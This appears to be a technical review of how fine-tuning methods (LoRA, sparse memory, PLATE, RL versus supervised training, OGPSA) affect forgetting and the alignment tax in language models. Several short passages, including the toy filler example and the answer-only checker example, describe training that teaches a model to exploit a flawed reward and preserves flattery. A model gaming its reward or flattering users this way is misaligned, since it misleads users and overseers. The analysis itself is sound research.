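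Cosentino fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning examples produced by DeepSeek-R1, using either PLATE or LoRA. Both methods raised scores on mathematics tests by about 13 points. LoRA lowered the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, by about 16 points, while PLATE barely changed it. In a smaller experiment, a network learned to recognize the digits 0–4 and then 5–9. Its accuracy on 0–4 fell by about 26 points with full fine-tuning, 7–9 points with LoRA and 1.85 points with PLATE.

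Cosentino also tested whether PLATE's choice of neurons or its choice of input directions matters, by replacing each with a random choice of the same size. On the digit task, with a smaller adapter, PLATE's forgetting was 0.20%. Choosing random neurons, or the least redundant ones, left it at about 0.19%, while using random or heavily used input directions raised it to 1.5–2.4%. In this experiment, retention depended on the input directions and hardly at all on the choice of neurons, although choosing redundant neurons helped the network learn the new digits slightly better.

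The weights give only an imperfect estimate of those inputs. In one type of attention matrix in Qwen2.5-3B, the directions estimated from the weights matched the real input signals no better than random directions did. Protection also weakened over longer sequences of tasks. After four tasks involving digits, accuracy on the first had fallen from 97.3% to 90.9%. When few parameters were trainable, LoRA sometimes learned the new task better.

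On a synthetic regression problem in the same paper, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, although it trained far fewer parameters.

### Sparse memory finetuning

Another approach is to change the network so that each input uses only a few of its parameters. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a 1.3-billion-parameter language model in which a memory layer replaces one of the feed-forward layers. The memory holds a million slots, each with a trainable key and value. For each token, each of the layer's four lookup heads reads only the 32 slots whose keys best match the token's internal representation, and the layer returns a weighted sum of their values.

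Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each slot a score borrowed from document search, known as TF-IDF:

score = (slot's share of reads in this batch) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of background batches, taken from general pretraining text, and n is how many of them read the slot. With N = 1,000, a slot that accounts for 1% of the current reads and is read in 10 background batches scores 0.045. A slot with 2% of the current reads that is read in 900 background batches scores 0.002. The method updates the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main experiment, and freezes everything else for that step. It needs to store only the background counts, not the text.

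The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory, although the model learned about the same amount with each method. The training algorithm could explain part of the difference, since the sparse memory runs used plain gradient descent and the others used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Using plain gradient descent for LoRA and full fine-tuning reduced both forgetting and learning. When all three methods used AdamW, sparse memory still caused the least forgetting.

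Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, found a clearer reduction in new learning. They added memory layers to a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it on 60,000 medical exam questions. They checked for forgetting with general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and with perplexity on WikiText, a measure of how poorly a model predicts encyclopedia text.

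| Method | Medical exam accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Sparse memory kept nearly all of the measured old knowledge but gained only about half as much as LoRA on the medical questions. It is unclear how much of the retention comes from localizing the updates, because a LoRA run stopped at the same medical score might also have forgotten less, and because the memory layers were trained separately on general conversations before the medical training. Lin and colleagues addressed the difference in learning by trying many settings of each method, and sparse memory had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

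*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared TF-IDF with a score based on KL divergence as ways of choosing the slots. TF-IDF preserved more when the model trained on TriviaQA, while the KL score worked better on another question set.

### The trainable parameters change the ranking of methods

Comparisons of continual-learning methods usually fix the set of trainable parameters and vary only the method. Iordache and colleagues varied both. They trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network made of eight blocks, with five methods, including versions of EWC and GEM. In each run they trained either all eight blocks or only the last one, two, three or six. They repeated this on five image datasets, with 11 task orders for each dataset.

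They then ranked the methods by accuracy at each depth and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average τ ranged from 0.49 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, to 0.79 on KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters. This means that changing the depth reversed the order of about one pair of methods in four on Fashion-MNIST and one in ten on KMNIST. The rankings differed most between the shallowest and deepest settings. Forgetting generally increased as more blocks became trainable.

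Some of the reversals may come from poor settings, since the researchers did not tune each method separately for each depth. The network also started from random weights, so the frozen blocks were untrained, unlike the frozen layers of a pretrained language model. Even so, the result suggests that the method that best protects old abilities under full fine-tuning may not be the best one with LoRA or a parameter mask.

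### Provable retention in small environments

Unlike the methods above, SafeAdapt guarantees that the network will keep an old behaviour, for reinforcement learning agents in small worlds. It first lists every state in which some action is unsafe. It then computes a box around the old parameters, with a separate width for each parameter, such that every policy in the box chooses a safe action in all the listed states. It checks this by calculating the range of outputs the network could produce within the box. During training on the new task, it clips the parameters back into the box after every step.

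The test for each state is whether its n safe actions have a combined probability greater than n/(n + 1). With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%. Above it, at least one safe action has a probability over 25% and every unsafe action has less than 25%, so the most probable action is safe.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in Frozen Lake, a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The agent learned one layout and then a second with holes in different places. With EWC, the agent mastered the second layout in all 10 runs, but when it returned to the first, it avoided the holes in only 60% of runs and reached the goal in 30%. With SafeAdapt, the agent mastered the second layout in every run, and when it returned to the first, it avoided the holes in every run and reached the goal in 90%.

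The guarantee covers only the specified property. In a second game, where the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, SafeAdapt preserved safety, but the agent's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as without protection.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, ICML 2026) presents CertAlign, a method that guarantees that the policy retains its behaviour on the old task. In Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game, CertAlign was the only method tested that preserved this behaviour both provably and in practice, and the agents could still learn something new.

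Extending such guarantees to language models would be difficult. SafeAdapt's proof requires a finite list of states with their unsafe actions, and nobody can list every prompt a chatbot might receive. The calculated output ranges also become looser in deeper networks, which shrinks the region the method can certify.

### A correct objective is taken for granted

Localized updates can greatly reduce forgetting on the old tasks that researchers measure, though they usually limit new learning somewhat. But these studies treat the new task's objective as correct. The medical questions have an answer key, the digits have labels, and in Frozen Lake the designers want the agent to reach the goal. A higher score on the new task therefore always counts as learning, and the experiments have no separate true reward that could show whether the score came from exploiting the objective.

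An update can pass every test in this literature while teaching a model to exploit its reward. Suppose the wanted token in context A of the two-weight model is filler that an imperfect reward overvalues. Training only the second weight still raises the filler's probability from 0.50 to 0.62 and leaves the model's behavior in context B unchanged. A continual-learning benchmark would count this as successful learning with no forgetting, even though users would get more filler.

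The methods are also designed to preserve old behaviour, so if a model already flatters its users, they may preserve the flattery too. A restriction that slows new learning, as sparse memory did on the medical questions, might also slow the learning of an exploit. It would be a defence against reward hacking only if it slowed the exploit more than the improvement the developers wanted, and measuring that requires an experiment with a flawed reward.

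## What predicts forgetting: which weights change, or how far outputs move?

Many continual-learning methods assume that a model will keep its old abilities if training changes few weights, or changes them only slightly. Results from reinforcement learning on language models looked like strong evidence for this. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it changed only about 5–30% of the parameters in the models they compared, far fewer than supervised fine-tuning did. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning also preserves existing abilities better, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that the sparse updates might be the reason.

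In the same paper, sparsity also seems to depend on how close the training data are to what the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning left about 90% of the parameters unchanged when the model trained on correct answers it had written itself, while DPO left only about 7% unchanged when the training responses were unlike the model's own. The closeness of the data might also explain why old abilities are preserved, in which case the sparsity would be only a side effect.

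### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO without a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the supervised runs for mathematics and chemistry, they trained the model to imitate correct answers written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval.

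A model that learns less usually forgets less, so comparing one reinforcement learning run with one supervised fine-tuning run could mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and the old benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the old scores barely moved as the new task improved. With supervised fine-tuning, the old scores fell. They fell most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss. Using models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did not improve the supervised trade-off on chemistry.

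The pattern also held for OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot. The researchers trained it to pick up a can in a simulator, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

Looking for the cause required hundreds of runs, so they built a toy task called ParityMNIST. They first trained a small network on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing. For the digits, any answer with the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit with the right parity. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used two labels for each parity.

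Forgetting in all these runs followed a single curve when plotted against forward KL divergence on the new task. Forward KL is the average of log(reference probability / policy probability), weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The penalty used in RLHF swaps the two models in this formula. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting explained by a quadratic fit to each measure.

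| Measure of change | R² on ParityMNIST |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Total variation (total difference in probabilities) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (largest stretch in any direction) | 0.58 |
| Change in internal signals, L2 | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes the Fisher-weighted change in a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this measure predicted forgetting less well than output drift on the new task, even though they computed the Fisher values on inputs from the old task. In some runs the weights changed a lot without forgetting, while in others the model forgot after small changes.

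In the language models, forward KL had a lower R² of 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. The 0.96 comes from a three-layer network with one old task, so 0.71 is the better guide to what a developer could expect.

### An oracle that forgot less than reinforcement learning

If output drift determines forgetting, supervised training should cause little forgetting when its labels require little drift. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with "oracle" labels. For each digit, they took the initial network's probabilities, removed the answers with the wrong parity, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and drew a label from the result. Training on these labels gave a better trade-off than reinforcement learning.

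Two equally accurate policies can drift from the initial model by different amounts. Suppose the initial model gives an image of a 4 the labels 0, 4 and 7 with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and that both 0 and 4 count as correct. One trained policy gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Both are right 98% of the time, but their forward KL divergences from the initial model are 0.30 and 1.31 nats. The second is larger because that policy also cut the probability of 4 from 0.4 to 0.02, which wasn't needed for accuracy.

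Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. In these experiments, the trade-off depended more on the answers the model learned to give than on the training algorithm.

### On-policy data

On-policy data are responses generated by the policy as it currently stands. GRPO uses such data, and it also makes incorrect responses less probable. To find out which of these reduces forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry task:

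| Source of responses | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed, from outside | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE samples responses from the policy and trains only on the correct ones. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so the difference came from the on-policy data. A preference method that trains on another model's responses may therefore not retain earlier abilities as well as reinforcement learning does.

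The mathematical argument assumes a reward of 0 or 1. If we sample responses from the policy and discard those with a reward of 0, the rest keep their original proportions and form a new distribution. Of all the distributions that always earn the reward, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy. A reinforcement learning step moves the policy toward it, and under idealized conditions repeated steps lead to the rewarded policy closest to the starting point. Neural networks do not meet those conditions exactly, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not guarantee this result for them.

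The theorem applies to whatever reward the training uses, including a flawed one. Suppose a model solves a problem soundly 30% of the time, guesses the right answer with invented reasoning 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. A checker that grades only the final answer rewards both the sound solutions and the lucky guesses. Of the policies that always earn the reward, the one closest to the original model reasons soundly 75% of the time and guesses 25% of the time. The small KL divergence has protected the model's other abilities, but the exploit is now two and a half times as common.

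In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same view of on-policy data with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After supervised training on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 25.5 points on the puzzles but lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points on the puzzles and lost none on the other tasks.

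Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to this trade-off, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found no large effect from removing it. The penalty is therefore not the main reason reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model.

Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting when a model was trained on its own answers and all of them came from the initial model, but little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Mukherjee and colleagues had found very sparse updates after training on a model's own initial answers. The two groups used different models and learning rates, but together their results suggest that a sparse update can still cause forgetting.

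*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes part of the forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts one continuation but the training text has another. These tokens are common in supervised data but rare in text the model generates itself. When the researchers excluded from the loss the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy (a measure of the model's uncertainty), forgetting nearly disappeared on their benchmarks.

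*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives how supervised training and reinforcement learning differ in forgetting, for a policy that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. Supervised training on only new examples drives the old behaviour's share towards zero at the optimum, while mixing in 10% old examples keeps it at 10%. Reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour, but the proof assumes a target that already includes it. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the initial policy did.

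Researchers disagree about how much more supervised fine-tuning forgets than on-policy training. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning with well-chosen learning rates and batch sizes achieves similar gains with far less forgetting, including on baselines taken from Shenfeld and colleagues. In one sequence of tasks, it retained old abilities about as well as SDFT, an on-policy method. Chen and colleagues had found that lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting but also lowered the score on the new task, though they compared only two rates. Some of the gap originally reported between the two kinds of training probably came from the choice of learning rate and batch size.

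### The dispute over sparsity

Shenfeld and colleagues had another reason to doubt that sparse updates preserve abilities. When they repeated their training in float32 instead of BF16, a less precise number format, performance was identical but the updates were no longer sparse. They concluded that the sparsity came from rounding in BF16. The weight changes had full rank under every algorithm they tested.

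Zhu and colleagues replied that rounding makes the sparsity visible but does not determine which weights change. To test whether the pretrained model's structure determines this, they rotated the weights in some layers without changing the network's outputs. The overlap between the weights changed in different runs then fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others.

They also questioned the original measurements. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring BF16 values are only about 0.000008 apart, so this rule misses some real changes. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, one model's sparsity falls from 81% to 52% with a much stricter tolerance. Zhu and colleagues used a rule that adjusts to the size of each weight and found sparsity of 36–92% after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–19%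 after supervised fine-tuning.

Measurements in two papers support the rounding explanation and the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) tracked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model during GRPO. Each step changed more than 99% of the float32 weights but less than 1% of the weights in the BF16 copy. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) again found that fewer BF16 weights changed after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. It found most of the changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues had found them spread evenly across layers.

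Miahi and Belilovsky use the learning rate to reconcile the accounts. In their experiments, GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so reinforcement learning needs small steps, which BF16 often rounds away. But developers still have to account for the format. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that training that stores weights only in BF16 needs larger learning rates to make up for the updates lost to rounding.

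Both sides can be right, because the largest changes may follow a stable pattern while how many weights stay unchanged depends on the number format. But if the same training works equally well when every weight changes, the count of unchanged weights is a poor explanation for its success.

### Where KL divergence fails as a predictor

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting in their own models. A straight line would therefore account for 0.27 of the variation (0.52 squared). That is well below the 0.71 reported by Shenfeld and colleagues, although they fitted a curve and used other tasks.

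GRPO had low KL and little forgetting, but KL did not predict which of the two supervised methods would forget more. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MMLU lost 14.0 points on other tasks at a KL of 3.0 when it imitated its own initial answers, but 11.9 points at a KL of 9.2 when it imitated a larger model. KL predicted forgetting even less well across tasks, since a small Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO lost nothing at a KL of 70.6. Differences in response length may explain some of that, and each KL estimate used only 100 examples.

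*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also found that KL divergence did not consistently predict forgetting, in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, runs with more KL divergence forgot more, but on another, a biomedical question set, they often lost less of their ability to follow instructions. Each correlation used only six runs, so these results weaken the claim of a general law but don't establish an alternative.

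There is a mathematical reason to expect such failures. *TMS* (2026) proves a bound for any score between 0 and 1:

|change in average score| ≤ E[√(2 · KL(π ‖ π_ref))]

The average E runs over the prompts that test the old ability. If the policy has drifted by 0.005 nats on each of those prompts, the score has changed by at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Shenfeld and colleagues instead measured drift on the new task's prompts, because developers can do so without knowing every old task, but this drift does not give the same guarantee. *RL Forgets!* proves a similar bound for reinforcement learning and concludes that limiting drift on the new data prevents forgetting only when the new data resemble the old.

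In the two-weight model, for example, both masks produced the same drift in context A, where the model was learning, but only one of them changed the old behaviour in context B.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change predicts forgetting poorly in ordinary training, but they did not deliberately protect any parameters. Their results therefore don't show that carefully localized updates would fail, since a good mask could reduce drift on old prompts without changing it on new ones.

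When old data are available, developers can limit that drift directly. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a KL penalty on replayed old text prevented forgetting better than training on that text again. The model can generate the replayed text, which helps when the original data are unavailable. Low learning rates also reduced forgetting, but training then took many more steps.

### What happens when sparsity is imposed

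A developer can't tell from an unrestricted run that changes few weights which weights to freeze, or whether the rest are dispensable. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, tested this by undoing part of a finished update. When they returned a random half of the parameters to their values before training, average accuracy on six reasoning tests fell from 35.5% to 29.9% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, but only from 29.3% to 28.4% for the one trained with supervised fine-tuning. Undoing a tenth of the supervised update even raised accuracy slightly.

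They also dropped a new random half of the gradient at every step. Performance fell by 4.2 points with reinforcement learning and by 0.7 with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised updates were much larger and seem to contain more redundancy, while reinforcement learning made small changes and relied on most of them. Removing part of an update that already looks sparse can therefore erase much of what the model learned.

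Yuan and colleagues used this finding in a method called MIFO, which alternates the two kinds of training. During each supervised phase, it freezes the parameters that reinforcement learning changed most, then unfreezes them afterward. MIFO performed well on reasoning tests, but it also selects the supervised examples and tokens, so we can't tell from its overall score how much the freezing helped.

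In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only a random 1% of the parameters, which matched or beat full training on three models and two kinds of task. Different random choices all worked, although they shared almost no parameters. This probably differs from Yuan and colleagues' results partly because a mask fixed from the start lets the trainable weights compensate throughout training, whereas pruning breaks up a solution the model has already learned.

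The success of random masks also weakens the idea that reinforcement learning needs one special set of weights. A model can learn the new task through changes to many different sets of weights, but this result doesn't show which set can be changed with the least harm to its old abilities.

Some masks reduce forgetting only because they reduce learning. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) taught models new facts while freezing different parts of the network. Models trained only in their attention layers, which pass information between tokens, forgot fewer old facts but also learned fewer new ones. Forgetting rose with the number of new facts learned, whichever parameters the researchers froze. KL divergence from the starting model can also grow slowly because a model is learning poorly, as happened when Zhu and colleagues restricted reinforcement learning to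 the principal weights.

A fair test of a mask therefore compares it with full training on old tasks, at the same level of new learning. Some of the best evidence of this kind is for sparse memory finetuning. Lin and colleagues' version learned about as much as full fine-tuning and forgot far less. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, sparse memory finetuning adapted quickly with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged mathematical reasoning. These methods limit the number of weights that change, and they also limit interference with old inputs by avoiding memory slots that background text often uses.

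## Restricting parameters and directions during alignment

As with forgetting in general, a localized update may lower the alignment tax only because the model learned less. In alignment training, researchers measure learning by increases in reward, refusals of harmful requests, or agreement with human preferences.

### LoRA and weight averaging

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compared several ways to reduce the alignment tax on OpenLLaMA-3B. The researchers taught the model to follow instructions, then repeatedly had it write several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

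The remedies included LoRA, early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights or outputs, and weight averaging. Averaging needs no further training. It mixes the weights from before RLHF, θ₀, with the weights from after it, θ:

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps the model closer to its starting point. All these remedies lowered both the tax and the reward. Averaging had a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also beat replaying old pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the researchers replayed four times as much text as there was RLHF data.

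Averaging all the layers shrinks the whole update without localizing it. The researchers also averaged only a third of the layers at a time, and averaging just the earliest third raised both the reward and the scores on old tasks. They suggest that early layers represent basic features, such as word meanings, which the old tasks and the alignment task both use. Choosing a separate α for each third then improved on a single α for the whole model.

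Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, found the same trade-off when they merged models after training. The merged model recovered its benchmark scores but did worse on two tests of how much people would like its answers. They therefore merged at every training step:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)F(Δθ) + αF(τ)

Δθ is the ordinary update, and τ is the change supervised fine-tuning made to the pretrained model. F keeps a random selection of entries and sets the rest to zero. The selection changes at every step, so any parameter can still change over a full run. With this version, Lu and colleagues report higher rewards and a lower alignment tax than with ordinary training or one-off merging, on Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters.

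### How OGPSA works

None of these methods checks whether a particular update would harm an old ability. OGPSA (Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment), which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses a small set of examples to do this. It works as follows:

1. Choose a few small reference datasets, one for each kind of ability to protect. The main experiments used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
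2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each dataset, which gives reference gradients g₁ and g₂.
3. Turn these into perpendicular directions of length 1, using the Gram-Schmidt process. The first direction is u₁ = g₁/‖g₁‖. For the second, subtract from g₂ the part that lies along u₁, then divide the remainder by its length. If the remainder is very small, discard it, because g₂ adds almost nothing new.
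4. At each safety training step, compute the safety gradient g and remove the part that lies along the protected directions: g̃ = g − Σⱼ⟨g, uⱼ⟩uⱼ.
5. Update the parameters using g̃, and recompute the protected directions every K steps.

Suppose a model has three parameters, the reference gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the safety gradient is (−2, 1, 2). Gram-Schmidt gives the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the projected safety gradient is (0, 0, 2). With a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step lowers the safety loss by about 0.09 but raises the two reference losses by about 0.02 and 0.01. The projected step lowers the safety loss by only about 0.04 and leaves the reference losses roughly unchanged.

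These figures come from a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current parameters:

L_ref(θ + Δθ) ≈ L_ref(θ) + ⟨g_ref, Δθ⟩

The update Δθ = −ηg̃ is perpendicular to every reference gradient, so the last term is zero. Sun and colleagues also prove that no other direction with this property lowers the safety loss faster. They split the safety gradient into g = g_∥ + g_⊥, where g_∥ lies in the protected subspace and g_⊥ is perpendicular to it. Any allowed unit vector v is perpendicular to g_∥, so ⟨g, v⟩ = ⟨g_⊥, v⟩. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this inner product is at least −‖g_⊥‖, with equality only when v = −g_⊥/‖g_⊥‖, which is the direction of OGPSA's update.

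The guarantee holds only for the reference losses, and only for small steps of plain gradient descent. An optimizer such as AdamW rescales each parameter's step separately, so its update is generally not perpendicular to the reference gradients even if the gradient was. The method also removes only two directions out of about 8 billion, so it can help only if much of the damage lies along those two. The rest of the update could still teach either the intended behaviour or an exploit.

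The protected directions also become outdated as the parameters change. Sun and colleagues recomputed them every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in DPO. When they computed the directions only once in a DPO run, accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 1.50%, about the same as without projection (1.57%). Recomputing the directions every 5 steps raised accuracy to 3.35%.

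Updating the directions more often also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. Its score on StrongReject, which tests this resistance, was 63.6% without projection, 72.6% with updates every 5 steps and 80.6% with updates every 2 steps. The first-order argument doesn't explain this improvement, because projection can't make a small step lower the safety loss faster.

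Training took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Training with 10,000 general examples mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes.

### What OGPSA preserved

Sun and colleagues tested Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two models that could already follow instructions. They trained each one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO. The 10,000 training prompts came from a safety dataset, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a refusal to each. SFT trained the models to imitate these refusals, and DPO trained them to prefer the refusals to unsafe answers.

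The table gives Llama's scores, in percent, before training and after SFT followed by DPO. The first four benchmarks measure safety, mostly as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. The last column shows how much each benchmark contributes to OGPSA's lead over ordinary training in average gain, the paper's main measure.

| Benchmark | Before | Ordinary training | LoRA | OGPSA | Points added to OGPSA's lead |
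|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.5 | 91.5 | +0.5 |
| WildChat (toxic conversations) | 15.8 | 59.4 | 80.8 | 45.8 | −8.6 |
| Stereotype questions | 89.9 | 72.6 | 58.1 | 88.1 | +1.7 |
| StrongReject (jailbreaks) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 94.5 | −1.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.90 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 3.28 | +15.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.9 | 26.9 | 10.3 | 28.0 | +0.4 |
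| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 61.2 | 70.0 | +0.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 16.8 | 57.7 | +2.1 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 86.6 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 85.0 | +0.1 |
| AdvGLUE (misleading wording) | 46.3 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 43.7 | +2.0 |

The average gain was 19.74% with ordinary training and 32.98% with OGPSA, a difference of 13.2 points. To get these figures, Sun and colleagues divided the change on each benchmark by the score before training, then averaged the ten results. This gives enormous weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. On SimpleQA, the calculation is:

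Ordinary training: (0.28 − 1.90)/1.90 = −85.3%

OGPSA: (3.28 − 1.90)/1.90 = +72.6%

The difference is 157.9 points, or 15.8 points when averaged over ten benchmarks. A change of 3 percentage points in SimpleQA accuracy therefore contributes more than OGPSA's entire lead. Leaving out SimpleQA reverses the ranking, with an average gain of 31.4% for ordinary training and 28.6% for OGPSA. With Qwen, SimpleQA contributes 7.5 points of OGPSA's 8.8-point lead, and leaving it out shrinks the lead to 1.4 points.

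The average is still unfair without SimpleQA, because scores on WildChat also started low, and ordinary training does better on it. Without either benchmark, OGPSA leads again on Llama, by 8.4% to 0.8%. The ranking depends so heavily on which benchmarks we include that we can learn little from the average gain.

Averaging the raw scores gives a more useful comparison. The next table shows separate averages for the four safety benchmarks and the six general ones, again after SFT followed by DPO. "Weight averaging" mixes the model's weights from before and after training, and "general data" adds 10,000 general examples to the safety data.

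| Method | Llama safety | Llama general | Qwen safety | Qwen general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 43.1 | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| LoRA | 80.1 | 32.8 | 89.2 | 42.9 |
| Weight averaging | 72.7 | 48.2 | 77.6 | 54.5 |
| General data | 69.2 | 48.0 | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| OGPSA | 80.0 | 47.9 | 87.8 | 55.0 |

By this measure, OGPSA reduced the alignment tax from 6.3 to 1.4 points on Llama and from 5.1 to 1.9 on Qwen, with almost no change in average safety. Weight averaging and general data preserved about as much general ability but lost much more safety. These results are considerably better evidence for OGPSA than the average gain.

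OGPSA also had a higher score than ordinary training on IFEval, a test of instruction following, in all six combinations of model and training method. In Llama's DPO run, for instance, the score fell from 67.3% to 41.2% with ordinary training but only to 63.8% with OGPSA. Some of the other differences are too small to mean much. Qwen's score after DPO was 63.2% with ordinary training and 63.4% with OGPSA, and the paper gives no error bars. Changing the number of reference examples between 50 and 200 moved that score between 61.2% and 64.3%, with no clear pattern.

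It is also unclear which abilities the reference gradients protect. In Qwen's DPO run, using only the helpfulness examples as reference data raised the SimpleQA score from 1.57% to 1.94%, while using only the truthfulness examples raised it to 3.17%. This suggests that each dataset protects related abilities. But in an SFT run, 200 school mathematics problems raised the score from 0.79% to 3.44%, almost as much as the usual reference data (3.61%).

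Mathematics problems are unlikely to protect a model's knowledge of trivia in particular. One possible explanation is that safety training makes the model reluctant to answer questions in general, and projection removes some of this reluctance. This would also explain why Llama answered more SimpleQA questions correctly after training with OGPSA than before. The four safety benchmarks can't test this explanation, because they don't penalize a model for refusing harmless requests.

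### When LoRA lowers the tax

LoRA performed badly in these experiments. In Llama's SFT-DPO run, IFEval fell to 16.8%, compared with 43.3% after ordinary training. GPQA fell to 10.3%, below the 25% or so expected from random guessing on its four-option questions. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, so lost knowledge can't be the whole explanation. LoRA scored higher than ordinary training on IFEval in only one of the six combinations, Llama with DPO alone, where it scored 59.0% compared with 41.2%.

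The learning rate may be partly responsible. Sun and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for training all the parameters. LoRA often needs a higher rate, but they did not report results for other rates, so the comparison doesn't show what a rank limit does by itself.

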